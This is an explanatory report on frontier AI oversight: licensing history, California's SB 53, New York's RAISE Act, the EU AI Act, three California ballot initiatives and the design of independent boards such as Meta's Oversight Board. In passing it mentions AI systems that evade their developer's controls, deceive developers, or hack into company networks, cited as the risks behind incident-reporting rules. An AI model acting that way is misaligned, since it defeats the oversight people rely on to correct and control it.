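# Oversight boards and pre-approval requirements for frontier AI developers

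## What oversight and approval mean, and what the law already requires

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains or controls AI systems at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. These companies mostly decide for themselves when a new system is ready to use or sell. Several proposals would give outsiders part of that decision. One idea is an oversight board, a body outside a company's management that reviews its conduct and whose decisions may be binding or only advisory. Another is pre-approval, a rule that a company may not take a certain step until an authority permits it. Some proposals would also require developers to help workers who lose jobs or income because AI takes over their work. Three ballot initiatives filed in California in December 2025 combined these ideas in detailed legal text, while most other proposals include only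 one or two of them.

### From training to release

A developer trains a frontier model by running huge amounts of text, images and computer code through a neural network, on thousands of specialised chips, for weeks or months. This adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and carry out long tasks. Employees, and sometimes outside experts, then test it for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and the developer adds safeguards. Staff often use the model inside the company before any customer does. At release, the developer either sells access over the internet, which it can later cut off, or publishes the weights for anyone to download, which makes the system an open-weight model that the developer cannot take back.

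An outsider could intervene at four points. Before training, a refusal costs the developer least, but there is no model to test yet. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, their summary of a 2023 white paper, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager warned that nobody can reliably predict a new model's capabilities, and that some are discovered only through intensive testing. A check before internal use would catch a model that could do harm without being released to the public, for instance by evading its developer's controls. Before public release, the outsider can examine a finished model and delay its launch, and licensing proposals have tended to focus on this point. After release, evidence from real use can change the assessment, because users find new abilities in a model when they connect it to other software or train it further, but the harm may already have happened by then.

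### Five forms of control

Legal controls differ in how much they leave the company to decide. The weakest is disclosure, which requires the company to publish certain facts and leaves others to draw conclusions, as with ingredient lists on food. Under a notice requirement, the company must tell an authority before it acts and may go ahead unless the authority objects. Certification is a periodic finding that a company meets a standard, and it may qualify the company for lighter review. Under step-by-step approval, the company may not start the next step until an official has approved the last one. A builder, for example, may not put up the walls until an inspector has accepted the foundations. A licence to operate covers the whole business. A pharmacy may not sell any prescription medicine without one, and must close if the authority withdraws it.

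The order is rough, because a rule's details can move it up or down. A notice requirement works almost like approval if it comes with a long waiting period and a broad power to object. If approval takes effect automatically when the authority misses its deadline, the requirement is not much stricter than notice. A licence that any applicant can get by filling in a form is little more than registration.

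All five apply before anyone is harmed, whereas liability applies afterwards. Injured people sue, a court orders compensation, and the prospect of paying gives companies a reason to take care. No official has to foresee the danger, and the developer, who knows the system best, chooses the precautions. But the victims must prove what caused their injury, and compensation after a very large disaster could exceed everything the company owns. Anderljung and colleagues left open whether liability for frontier models should complement regulation or could replace it in some settings.

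### How licensing entered AI policy

The best-known early call for licences came from the industry. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI systems above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke licences. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes 2023 as a year when OpenAI "openly advocated" licensing and safety was a high priority for many governments.

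*Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper published that summer, gave the fullest reasoning for the idea. It based its case on three difficulties: dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, safeguards fail in use, and models spread through theft or open release to people who could never have trained them. Since self-regulation was unlikely to be enough, the paper proposed a process for writing safety standards, ways for regulators to see what developers are doing, and means of enforcement. It raised licensing only as a means of enforcement, which a government might "perhaps" set up for the release of frontier models and potentially for their development. Anderljung and colleagues left open whether licensing was warranted or feasible yet. They also acknowledged that employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had helped write the paper, and said it was healthy for readers to be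 suspicious for that reason.

In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published an outline for a law under which an independent oversight body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models. The outline combined licensing with liability for harm. Congress enacted neither this outline nor a more specific plan that four other senators published in April 2024. AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), an archive copy of the later plan, covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) that are either general-purpose or meant for sensitive fields such as bioengineering. A developer would notify an oversight body before training, then undergo an evaluation and obtain a licence before release. The evaluation would cover only safeguards against biological,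 chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. Licences would come in tiers, so a low-risk model might qualify for open release while a riskier one might be limited to vetted customers. The senators left Congress to choose the overseer, which could be a new agency, the Department of Commerce, the Department of Energy or an interagency committee.

California came closer to a binding law with SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of at least $100 million. Developers would have had to test their models, submit to yearly outside audits and keep the ability to fully shut down a model. Companies renting out large amounts of computing power would have had to verify their customers' identities. Brookings' *Can California fill the federal void on frontier AI regulation* describes a version that would also have created a Frontier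 Model Division within the state's Department of Technology. Even this bill let developers decide whether to release a model. Both chambers passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. According to CSIS, the shutdown requirement was among the bill's most controversial provisions, and none of the later state bills CSIS examined revived it.

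*AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compared five governance plans, including the white paper, the four senators' framework and SB 1047, and found no consensus on which techniques best reduce the risks. This gap in the proposals matters more for approval than for disclosure, because a company can publish its test results even if experts disagree about what they mean, but an official deciding whether to grant approval needs a standard to apply.

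### What binds developers now

After the veto, Newsom commissioned experts to advise on next steps. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended an approach it called "trust but verify", and the legislature based SB 53 on it. In *Trust but Verify*, Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain this approach as a response to a dilemma. Regulating too early may entrench the wrong methods, but waiting too long leaves people exposed. The law therefore lets companies design their own precautions and requires them to produce evidence that legislators can use later.

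Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the most duties. They must publish a safety framework explaining how they identify and reduce catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. They must also publish a report with summaries of their risk assessments before or when they release a new model. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. They have 15 days to report a critical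 safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

No official has to approve any of these documents before a developer releases a model. The law does make a company's own promises legally binding, because the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the published framework. The company may change that framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer can therefore lawfully lower a safety threshold it finds inconvenient, as long as it discloses the change.

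Late amendments weakened the bill. An analysis for the California State Assembly records that they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, moved risk assessments for internal use from public disclosure to confidential summaries, and narrowed several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. As a result, an AI system that breaks into a company's network, injures nobody and does modest damage would ordinarily fall outside the definition of a reportable incident, unless it had also deceived its own developer in a way that raised catastrophic risk. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 had not covered a hack involving OpenAI, and that Wiener, who also wrote SB 53, called this a mistake.

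New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, was softened in a similar way. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing models that pose certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), though it would not have required a permit. The final version drops this ban. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Most of the text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* follows California's almost word for word, with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents and fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

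One clause of the RAISE Act requires large developers to register, but not to obtain a licence. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The statement contains names, addresses, major owners and contact persons, but nothing about the safety of any model, and the clause gives the office no grounds for turning a developer down. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day. However, the office can write further reporting rules, and developers must pay its costs.

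Illinois has gone further than any other state in checking what companies report. Its law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, is the first in the country to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). California and New York had both considered requiring outside evaluation but dropped it.

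The European Union's AI Act covers more models and more kinds of harm. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Heavier duties apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and to smaller models that the European AI Office designates. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. They must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets or will meet the threshold, but the notice does not suspend training or release. A voluntary code of practice explains these duties in more detail and calls for outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the provider cannot find a qualified expert.

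Europe differs most from the American states in what officials can do afterwards. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, gain access to models for testing and require corrective measures, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Act also lets the Commission order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. The European Union's decision to postpone its separate rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 does not affect these powers. It is less certain whether the AI Office can use them well. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites an estimate that the office needs at least 160 staff for general-purpose models by 2030, and that its planned staffing and budget look inadequate.

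| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Act (EU), most capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Commission enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| Models covered | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁵ operations, or by designation |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in danger | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
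| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Official approval before release | None | None | None |

Opinions differ on whether the law should stop at transparency. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. That objection is hard to answer for the law as it stood at the end of 2025, and California has only partly addressed it since. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes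 one new law that creates a voluntary class of state-approved auditors and another that will require auditors to register from 2029. Neither requires developers to hire an auditor. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend, by 16 November, whether independent verification should become compulsory.

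## The three California ballot initiatives

SB 1047 and SB 53 both began in the state legislature, as the Carnegie Endowment notes, but Californians can also write a law themselves and put it to a public vote through a ballot initiative. On 1 December 2025, two San Francisco Bay Area residents filed three initiatives proposing much stricter oversight of AI developers. Poornima Ramarao filed No. 25-0032, and Alexander Oldham filed Nos. 25-0033 and 25-0034. Each would have created a seven-member state body with a say over how AI companies expand their systems' capabilities. None of the three reached the ballot.

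An initiative's author, known as the proponent, first sends the text to the state attorney general, who writes an official title and summary. The proponent then has 180 days to gather signatures. Each measure needed 546,651 signatures, or 5% of the votes cast for governor in 2022, according to the California Secretary of State's *Proposed Initiative Enters Circulation* (2026). If enough voters sign, the measure goes on the ballot, where a simple majority makes it law. Ballotpedia's *Five ballot initiatives filed in California to regulate artificial intelligence* (2025) puts the average cost of a California initiative campaign in 2024 at nearly $8.5 million.

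### Former charities and public benefit companies

Ramarao is the mother of Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI employee who died in November 2024. ArcaMax reported that Balaji had blown the whistle on the company's use of copyrighted data. The Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI), which had opposed OpenAI's plans to restructure, sponsored Ramarao's measure.

The measure builds on the law of charitable trusts, under which property given for a charitable purpose must keep serving that purpose even if its holder changes legal form. The amended text, submitted as the *California Charitable Fraud Prevention Act* (Ramarao, 2026), covers research nonprofits that became for-profit companies, set up for-profit companies under their own control, or transferred substantial assets to such companies. It also covers the companies that received the assets and anyone else who received more than $100 million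 in assets from such a nonprofit.

OpenAI fits this description closely. It began as a nonprofit, and in October 2025 it turned its profit-making arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that commits itself to a public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control, according to Ballotpedia. Johnson (2026) reported for the news site CalMatters that the attorneys general of California and Delaware had accepted the plan after OpenAI agreed to place roughly 25% of its assets in a nonprofit. Ramarao's measure would have written OpenAI's promises to California's attorney general into state law. It would not have applied to Anthropic or Google because they were never charities.

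It would also have forced OpenAI to replace much of the Foundation's board. At least three-quarters of the directors of a controlling nonprofit would have had to be independent of the company, and at most one could have sat on both boards. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign site critical of the company, reports that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The exception for one shared director seems to be a drafting mistake, because that person must be a "Qualified Independent Director" and the text's definition of that term excludes anyone who serves on the company's board.

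According to Ballotpedia's *California Oversight of Nonprofit Scientific and Technological Research Organizations Initiative (2026)*, the first draft would have let the board reverse conversions dating back to 1 January 2024, but it covered only organisations with more than $1 billion in assets and a stated mission of research for the public good. Ramarao's amendments of January 2026 removed both the power to reverse past conversions and the asset threshold. Without the threshold, the measure might cover a private university or research hospital that transfers valuable patents to a start-up, because the text does not define "substantial" assets. Such an institution would have needed approval for new capabilities only if it was developing "transformative technology", which includes advanced AI.

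Oldham's first measure, No. 25-0033, was titled the California Public Benefit AI Accountability Act. It was aimed at AI companies that are nonprofits or public benefit corporations now, rather than at companies with a particular legal past. These companies say they serve humanity or the public, and each would have had to file a plan showing how, subject to approval by a new commission. The commission would also have held an annual public competition for better ideas.

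Official descriptions differ on which organizations the measure would cover. The California Attorney General's *Regulates Certain Public Benefit Corporations and Nonprofits* (2026) limits it to those incorporated under California law. OpenAI had announced that its new company would be a Delaware corporation, according to a passage quoted in a group of charities' *Coalition Request for Attorney General Action* (2025). Under the attorney general's wording, the measure would therefore have missed OpenAI, the industry's best-known public benefit company. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-033* (2026), a review by the state legislature's nonpartisan fiscal adviser, mentions only a "California nexus" and thresholds for computing spending. That could include a Delaware corporation based in San Francisco.

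### Large frontier companies

Oldham's second measure, No. 25-0034, ignores legal form and looks at what a company does and how big it is. Oldham (2026), in *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, defines a "Frontier AI Company" as one that meets all of these conditions:

1. **Research in California.** The company has its principal site for frontier AI research and development in the state, or at least 100 people there whose primary work is frontier AI research, development, safety or deployment.
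2. **Scale.** The company meets at least two of six criteria:
   - a market valuation above $10 billion, with AI a substantial part of its value or operations;
   - more than $1 billion raised for AI development;
   - more than $500 million a year spent on AI research and development;
   - more than $500 million a year in revenue from products or services that use AI;
   - training of AI systems with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or a threshold the commission adjusts;
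   - more than 500 employees worldwide in AI research, development, safety or deployment.
3. **Control of a highly capable system.** The company develops or keeps "exclusive operational control" over systems above a capability threshold. Such control covers the weights, training, modification and deployment settings, and the ability to shut the system down.

The new commission would have set the capability threshold by regulation. Until then, a system would have crossed it by meeting any one of three tests: being trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, passing professional examinations in at least three of five fields such as law and medicine, or working on complex tasks for more than 48 hours without human intervention.

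OpenAI would clearly qualify. It does its main research in San Francisco, investors value it at far more than $10 billion, and it has raised far more than $1 billion. It does not release the weights of its flagship models, and those models can pass the kinds of examination on the list. Anthropic, also based in San Francisco, would qualify for the same reasons. Google would qualify on different grounds. Its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, is based in London, but Google employs well over 100 AI researchers in California and easily exceeds the thresholds for research spending and revenue.

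DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, does its research in China, so it would fail the first condition and stay outside the measure however capable its models became and however many Californians used them. The measure also exempts systems that anyone may freely use, modify and redistribute, and DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models under permissive licences. A covered company could not have avoided review by publishing its weights, because the decision to publish would itself have counted as an expansion that had to be assessed first.

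Tying the test to the location of research helps keep the law within California's authority, but it also gives companies a reason to move. A developer that moved its main laboratory to another state and kept fewer than 100 frontier AI staff in California would no longer meet the definition. To discourage this, Oldham's text requires 90 days' notice before a company relocates its principal research and directs regulators to disregard transactions designed mainly to evade the law while operations continue in California. OpenAI had less freedom to leave than its competitors, because its concessions to the state included a commitment to remain in California, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

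### Demands, penalties and costs

| | No. 25-0032 | No. 25-0033 | No. 25-0034 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proponent | Poornima Ramarao | Alexander Oldham | Alexander Oldham |
| Covers | Research nonprofits that converted or moved substantial assets to a company, and the recipients | AI companies that are nonprofits or public benefit corporations | Large frontier AI companies with substantial research in California |
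| Main demands | Keep charitable promises; appoint independent directors; earn a yearly certificate | Show public benefit; help displaced workers; reduce risks | Register; maintain a plan against five kinds of harm, including job losses |
| Before a capability expansion | Approval | Approval | Usually notice, with possible delay |
| Main civil penalties | Up to $10 million for each unapproved expansion, plus the commercial gain; up to $20 million for evasion; in some cases, the full value of the charitable assets | 5% of annual gross revenue, rising to 100% if the company does not correct the violation | Up to 20% of California revenue during the violation |
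| Criminal penalties | Up to 1 year in jail | Up to 5 years in prison | 2 to 6 years in prison |
| Funding | Fees on covered bodies, partly based on assets | 1–2% of California gross revenue | Up to 0.5% of California revenue, with a maximum of $20 million a year |
| Estimated cost to the state per year | Millions to tens of millions of dollars, possibly low hundreds of millions | Tens of millions of dollars | Tens of millions of dollars |

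Ramarao's measure and Oldham's public benefit measure impose the strictest control, pre-approval, but only on companies with a particular legal history or status. The frontier measure would have covered more companies and applied more evenly to the leading developers in California, but it would mostly have required them to give notice. Its first draft was stricter. Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)* describes a commission that would have issued "capability licenses", which the amended text omits. The amended text still allows the commission to require approval for expansions that it classes as high-risk.

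The penalties also differ. Suppose a company with $4 billion a year in California revenue defies a delay order under the frontier measure and expands for three months. Its California revenue in that time would be about $1 billion, so the fine could reach $200 million. If OpenAI expanded without approval under Ramarao's measure, the fixed part of the fine could not exceed $10 million per violation, which is small for a company of its size. The order to give up the commercial gain would matter more, but it would be difficult to work out how much of a company's income comes from one unapproved improvement.

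Ramarao's measure also includes a far heavier sanction, the Charitable Asset Recapture Fee. A covered body would owe at least the full market value of its charitable assets if, for example, it seriously broke its agreement with the attorney general and did not fix the breach in time. For OpenAI, the fee could be many billions of dollars. It is uncertain whether the state could have collected it from OpenAI, because the measure makes payment a condition of the agreement that a nonprofit signs when it converts, and OpenAI had signed its agreement before Ramarao filed the measure.

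For ordinary running costs, the same company with $4 billion in California revenue would pay at most $20 million a year under the frontier measure, where the percentage and the cap give the same figure. Under the public benefit measure, it would pay between $40 million and $80 million. The Legislative Analyst's Office expected each of Oldham's commissions to cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year, which company payments would generally cover. A handful of companies paying the $20 million maximum would bring in that much, so the frontier measure's funding plan looks realistic. Funding would have been tighter at the start, because a commission needs staff before it can collect its first yearly payments. *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026) notes that the state could have advanced up to $10 million for this period, which the commission would have had to repay with interest within three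 years.

The cost of Ramarao's measure was harder to estimate. The office's *A.G. File No. 2025-032* (2026) gives a range from millions of dollars a year to possibly the low hundreds of millions. The cost would depend largely on how many organisations the measure covered and how often members of the public sued. They would have had a strong incentive to sue, since a successful plaintiff could keep 25% to 50% of the penalties. The office also assumed that every provision would take effect, although it was unclear whether the state and federal constitutions would allow them all.

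For all three measures, the office considered an indirect cost that could exceed the running costs. AI companies might change their research or investment in California, which would affect profits, jobs and tax revenue. The office called this outcome uncertain and reasonably did not estimate its size, because nobody could know how a commission that did not yet exist would use its powers.

### OpenAI's complaint and the end of the campaigns

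The attorney general issued titles and summaries for all three measures on 4 February 2026, which allowed signature gathering to begin. OpenAI had already filed its own initiative, on chatbots and children, on 5 December 2025. It competed with one from the head of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group. Both initiatives contained a clause that would cancel other AI safety measures on the same ballot if those measures won fewer votes.

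Oldham, who wrote two of the initiatives, had worked for years in his family's small boat-chartering business and had never run a political campaign. According to the San Francisco news site SFist, which drew on reports by Politico and the New York Post, he said he wrote the texts himself without lawyers or consultants and used chatbots for help with the legal details. He had not planned a serious campaign and only wanted to draw attention to the lack of accountability in AI.

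OpenAI suspected that others were involved. It asked the Fair Political Practices Commission, the state agency that enforces campaign and lobbying rules, to investigate Oldham's connections to the technology industry. His stepsister is a senior employee at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. His mother is a friend of Guy Ravine and has invested with him in the past. Ravine is an entrepreneur who lost a trademark case against OpenAI. OpenAI also questioned whether Oldham had ties to CANI, whose measure Ramarao had filed on the same day Oldham filed his.

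Oldham denied that any of these people or groups had a part in his measures. He said he and his stepsister had not been close since his stepfather died 20 years earlier, he had met Ravine a few times about ten years ago, and he had never heard of CANI. He called his stepsister's job at Anthropic "just a pure coincidence". Anthropic said it opposed the measures and had no association with them, and it objected to "what appears to be a personal attack on one of our employees". The family ties and the shared filing date explain why OpenAI asked questions, but they do not show that anyone paid for or directed the measures. Anthropic also had a business reason to oppose the frontier measure, which would have restricted it as much as OpenAI.

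OpenAI had made a similar complaint in 2025, when CANI was supporting a bill that could have obstructed OpenAI's restructuring. According to NewsTalk 98.7's *OpenAI Accuses Nonprofit of Violating Lobbying Laws, Ties to Musk*, OpenAI accused CANI of breaking state lobbying laws and hiding ties to Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who later became its rival. The campaign for Ramarao's measure later published an open letter asking Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and other wealthy people for financial support, but the letter does not show that Musk had given any.

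Oldham withdrew both of his measures within weeks of receiving permission to gather signatures. He blamed "threats and intimidation from primarily OpenAI" and said he had been naive. State elections official Joan Hackeling recorded the withdrawals on 26 February 2026 in *Withdrawal of 2010, Related to Artificial Intelligence* (the public benefit measure) and *Withdrawal of 2011, Related to Artificial Intelligence Worker Protection* (the frontier measure). 2010 and 2011 are the state's tracking numbers, not years. The measures would probably have failed even without the dispute, because Oldham had neither an organisation nor a plan to pay for more than half a million signatures.

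Ramarao's petition stayed open longer, with a final deadline of 3 August 2026, although the state had to verify signatures by 25 June for a measure to appear on that November's ballot. On 14 August, Hackeling (2026) notified county officials in *Failure of 2009, Related to Charitable Assets* that the petition had failed because the signatures filed statewide fell short of the required number.

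## What makes an oversight board independent

Each of the California measures would have created a seven-member board with power over AI companies. Such a board is of little use if the companies can control it, even if it is described as independent in a law or press release.

Five tests help to judge a board's independence. The most obvious is who appoints and removes its members, since members are less likely to vote against a company that can dismiss them for it. The second is who controls its funding, because a company that can cut off the money can close the board without disputing any of its decisions. The third is whether members have a personal interest in the developer's success. Someone who holds shares in the developer may lose money by delaying its next product, and someone who hopes to work there later has a reason to be agreeable. Fourth, the board needs the power to demand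 information. If managers choose what to hand over, the board can judge only their description of a model, not the model itself. Finally, the board's decisions must bind the company, or managers can ignore them.

Yoshino and Lemos (2026) set similar conditions in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*. Both sit on the board that reviews content decisions at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. They add that an oversight body should control its own membership. A state board cannot do this, because elected officials choose its members and answer to voters for the choice. A board independent of companies usually depends on someone else, such as a governor or a charitable donor.

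### The boards in the California measures

Oldham's frontier measure, No. 25-0034, would have created the California AI Safety Commission. Ramarao's measure, No. 25-0032, would have created the California Charitable Trust Oversight Board. Oldham and Ramarao chose different membership rules:

| | Oldham's commission | Ramarao's board |
|---|---|---|
| Appointed by | Governor (3, with Senate confirmation), attorney general (2), Senate Rules Committee (1), Speaker of the Assembly (1) | Governor (2), attorney general (2), secretary of state (1), controller (1), treasurer (1) |
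| Length of service | Six-year terms, renewable once | Four-year terms, at most two |
| Past work that disqualifies | In the last three years, a senior job at a frontier AI company or more than $100,000 from such companies in any year | In the last five years, any job or directorship at a covered body |
| After leaving | No job at a frontier AI company for five years | No job, consulting or pay from a covered body for three years |

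No single official would have chosen a majority of Oldham's commission, although the governor and the attorney general together would have chosen five of its seven members. Commissioners would have needed expertise in a relevant field, such as AI safety or corporate governance, and would have signed a public statement promising to put long-term public interests above those of the companies.

Ramarao added a committee of experts to screen candidates. Its nine members would have been three academics chosen by the University of California's Academic Senate, three people from organisations concerned with technology safety or ethics, and three specialists in nonprofit law chosen by the State Bar. The committee would have kept a public list of at least 30 qualified candidates. Officials would have had to give these candidates "primary consideration", but they could have appointed someone else who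 met the same criteria if they explained why in writing, so a purely political appointment would have been embarrassing but still possible.

The committee would also have stopped officials from weakening the board by leaving seats empty. If an official missed the deadline for filling a seat, the committee would have nominated someone, who would have joined the board unless the official rejected the nomination within 30 days. Oldham's text sets no deadline for filling vacancies, so a governor who disliked the commission could have left three seats empty.

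Attendance would have mattered on Ramarao's board because of its voting rules. Four members made a quorum, and a majority of those present decided ordinary questions, so three votes could have settled whether OpenAI could expand its systems' capabilities. Revoking a company's certificate required five votes, so with two seats empty, any one member could have blocked it.

Both texts allow removal only for cause. Ramarao's forbids removing members for their votes or policy views and lets a dismissed member appeal to a court. Oldham's list of causes includes "bias favoring regulated entities" but not bias against them. It also does not say who may remove a commissioner, so a court would probably have had to decide who could the first time a dispute arose.

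Oldham's rules also do not clearly cover shareholdings between $50,000 and $250,000 in a single frontier AI company. They disqualify anyone with more than $250,000. Someone with less than $50,000 may serve, but must disclose the holding and stay out of that company's cases. Read literally, the rules would have required a commissioner with $10,000 in Google's parent company to step aside from Google's cases, but one with $200,000 might not have had to.

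Ramarao's rules could exclude too many people. They bar anyone with a financial interest in a covered company or in its significant investors, suppliers or customers. Unlike Oldham's rules, they do not exempt diversified funds. Microsoft is a large investor in OpenAI, and most broad stock-market funds hold Microsoft shares, so a strict reading could have disqualified almost anyone with retirement savings.

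The bans on working for the industry are meant to limit the revolving door, the movement of people between a regulator and the companies it regulates. A well-paid researcher who left Anthropic to join Oldham's commission would have had to wait three years, serve a six-year term and then stay away from every frontier AI company for five more years, a total of 14 years outside the leading laboratories. Few people in the middle of a research career would accept that, so the commission would probably have found most of its members in universities, government and advocacy groups. It would have relied on its staff for much of its technical knowledge, and Oldham's text lets it pay them more than normal state salaries.

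Both boards could have issued subpoenas, which are legal orders to produce documents or testify. Oldham's commission could also have audited a company's operations in California, with help from outside evaluators it had certified as independent. But developers train many of their models in data centres outside the state, and a company could have argued that the commission had no authority over records kept there. Employees might have supplied some of the missing information. Under Oldham's measure, whistleblowers would have received 15% to 25% of the penalties collected if their information led to penalties above $1 million.

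The commission's orders would have been binding, subject to review by the courts. So would the decisions of Ramarao's board.

Compulsory fees would have funded both bodies, so a company could not have stopped paying after a decision it disliked. Oldham's measure would have limited the annual fee to 0.5% of a company's California revenue, with a cap of $20 million. Companies with more than $4 billion in California revenue would have reached that cap, so the maximum fee would have been a smaller share of revenue for larger companies. A company with $20 billion would have paid at most 0.1%.

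The cap would have kept the commission from depending too heavily on its largest payer, but it would also have prevented the commission's income from growing along with the companies it oversaw. The commission would also have had very few payers. If five companies each paid the maximum, it would have received $100 million a year and lost a fifth of that whenever one of them moved its research out of the state. That risk would have given the commission a reason to treat companies gently, which rules about appointments cannot remove.

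Ramarao's text would have barred the board from accepting donations from covered bodies or anyone with significant financial ties to them, while Oldham's would have let the commission accept gifts without limiting who could give them. However, Ramarao's board could not have spent its fees until the legislature appropriated the money, so politicians would have had some control over its budget.

### Meta's Oversight Board

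Companies have also set up boards to oversee themselves. Schuett's *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* defines an ethics board as a collective body intended to promote an organisation's ethical behaviour, and gives Meta's Oversight Board as an example. Meta launched it in 2019 after several crises. In July 2026, it had 20 members from different countries and professions (Oversight Board, 2026).

Users who think Meta wrongly removed a post or left one up can appeal to the Board. The Board selects a small number of cases, and Meta must carry out its rulings on them. The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's policies, which Meta must respond to but may reject.

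Meta pays for the Oversight Board through a separate trust, which makes it harder for managers to punish an unwelcome ruling by withholding money. The Board's *How We Are Governed* introduces the trustees, who stand between the company and the Board's members. Meta put $130 million into the trust at the start and has since added more. When the Board announced additional funding, it thanked Meta for its leadership in "building and continuing to support" the Board. A trust can protect money Meta has already paid, but the Board still needs Meta to keep contributing.

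Yoshino and Lemos report that the Board has issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By the Board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part. That is a respectable record for advice that Meta could have ignored. However, the figure counts a partly adopted recommendation the same as a fully adopted one, and a small clarification the same as a major policy change.

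*Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet* reports that the Board takes up a tiny fraction of the millions of requests it receives and can take months to reach a decision. According to the article, the Board also wants to work for other companies, which would boost its credibility and could bring in new money, but Meta has always controlled how much influence the Board has.

The Board's rulings bind Meta on individual posts but not on the policies behind them. In January 2025 Meta announced, without asking the Board, that it would end its US fact-checking programme and loosen its moderation rules. A coalition of more than 250 advocates, fact-checkers and other groups then urged the Board's members to resign together, as reported in Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest*. It argued that Meta had "abandoned any pretense of oversight".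 The episode is strong evidence that a company can obey every ruling and still make the most important decisions alone.

Members of the Board have nevertheless recommended its approach to AI companies. In December 2025, Carozza and Nossel (2025) compared AI companies with social media companies in *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media’s Tribulations*. In *Tying Tech to the Mast*, Nossel (2026) drew on her experience on the Board to assess what effective AI oversight would require. Her title refers to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. A company that accepts binding oversight similarly gives up some freedom now because it expects to be tempted later. In October 2026, the Board addressed AI developers in an open letter, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (Oversight Board, 2026).

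Yoshino and Lemos list minimum conditions for a board. The company should not be able to take back the board's funding. Members should have fixed, staggered terms, lose their seats only for cause, and come from around the world. The board should publish reasons for its decisions and have a duty to act within a defined remit. Its charter should separate binding decisions from advice, and the company should have to respond publicly to both. The board should also apply standards that the company cannot change for its own convenience, as Meta's Board does by using international human rights law.

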